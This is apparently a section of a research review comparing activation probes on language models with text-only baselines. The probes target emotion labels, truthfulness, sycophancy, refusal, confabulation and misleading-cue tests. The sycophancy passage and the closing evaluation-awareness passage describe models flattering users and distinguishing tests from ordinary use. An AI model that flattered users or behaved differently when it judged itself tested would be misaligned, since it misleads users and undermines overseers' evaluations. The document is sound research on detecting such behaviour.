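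The best probe scores 53.6 points above guessing, and word counts alone account for 44.6 of those points, or 83%. The probe scores nine points higher than the TF-IDF classifier, which means it makes about 20% fewer errors. As in the semantic class study, some of this gain could come from information about individual words in the deeper layers.

Twenty per cent probably understates what the model adds, because the labels overlap and no classifier could reach 100%. In pairwise tests, the probe distinguished "afraid" from "terrified" 60.3% of the time, slightly below the TF-IDF classifier's 61.4%. People may also disagree on that distinction. On "furious" and "grateful", the probe scored 98.0% and the classifier 87.5%, so using the model's vectors removed 84% of the classifier's errors. The model helps most with broad differences, and its contribution to finer ones is hard to judge without knowing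 how well a human reader would do.

### Truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal

Surface features of the text can reveal a benchmark's labels even when its designers have tried to prevent this. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested a revised version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier that used six surface features, such as word count and number of negations, identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. A truthfulness probe with 70% accuracy on this benchmark would barely beat that classifier, so its score would be almost no evidence about the model.

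Text baselines often score even higher for behaviour that leaves traces in the response. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, a TF-IDF classifier on the responses reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, and the probe was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the probe was 0.03 to 0.08 higher. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did.

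One solution is to probe the model before it has written anything. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed the last token of the prompt and compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines. The baselines used word counts, the topic, the expected difficulty of the question, and features such as the year mentioned.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Gain over the strongest baseline (points) |
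|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 |
| Question about events after the training cutoff | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 |
| Refusal or invented answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 |
| Refusal or invented answer | Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 |
| Refusal or invented answer | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 |

The probe for the training cutoff was 98.2% accurate, but text features alone reached 95.2%, mostly because the questions mention a year. The gains of two or three points need particular caution because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for each Qwen probe but the best of only four baselines, so the expected gain is slightly above zero even if the vectors add nothing.

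Kazei suggests that refusal is easier to detect because the model decides whether to refuse, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. This difficulty can't limit all probes for correctness equally, since on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the gain for correctness was 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 in Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the gain was only 5.8 points in a Qwen model larger than the Llama one.

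Differences between training and test data may explain why studies of harmful requests disagree. *False Sense of Security* used the same data splits for its word-count classifiers as for its probes, and most of the classifiers scored above 0.95 in accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained on synthetic texts and tested on other datasets, and word statistics did much worse than the probe. Word clues often fail to carry over between datasets, as they did for truth. A text baseline tested only on data like its training data can therefore make a probe look less useful than it would be in practice.

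A probe can outperform a word-count baseline but not every method that uses the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probes predicted from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. Their AUROC was 0.118 higher than the 0.641 of a TF-IDF classifier, but they did not outperform every other method that used the visible text.

### Tests with misleading cues

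On ordinary data, a probe could beat a text baseline by generalizing better from the same word cues. Suppose that requests containing the word "current" nearly always need live information. A word-count classifier will learn this, but it won't apply it to "latest" or "today" unless its training data includes enough examples of those words too. A language model's vectors may already group the three words together, in which case the probe would score higher without detecting whether a request needs live information.

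Researchers can rule this out with test items in which the cue points to the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three things about a request to an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. They then wrote 220 misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the assistant must search live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

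The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were correct. E5 is a pretrained model that turns a text into a single vector, so it is a stronger baseline than word counts.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| The same, with runs of characters | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.13 | 37.27 |
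| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grows from 8 points to 22, but the share of that baseline's errors it removes falls from 57% to 36%. The second result is stronger evidence because better use of the misleading cue would have lowered the probe's score, so the 22 points must come from other information. Probes on three other models scored between 58.18% and 62.27%, so the result isn't particular to Llama.

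The probe still lost 34 points, which suggests it relies on surface cues too. It was 97% accurate on misleading requests about whether something would change, but only 67% accurate on those about processing, which have two possible answers.

Choo and colleagues fixed the test set before they ran any probes and did not select requests by how well the probes or baselines did on them. Selecting only requests that a baseline got wrong would have guaranteed a gap between that baseline and the probes. However, GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them by labelling each one independently. This screening may have favoured requests that language models can easily interpret, which would help a probe on a language model more than it would help a word count.

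Misleading items can also reveal that a probe has learned the wrong property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model's vectors distinguish a test from ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. They then trained a new probe on pairs of prompts in which the format no longer predicted the label, and the error rate fell to 7.2%. The first probe had learned the format because format was enough to predict the labels in its training data. A text classifier trained on the same pairs as the second probe would show whether similar accuracy is possible without the model's vectors.
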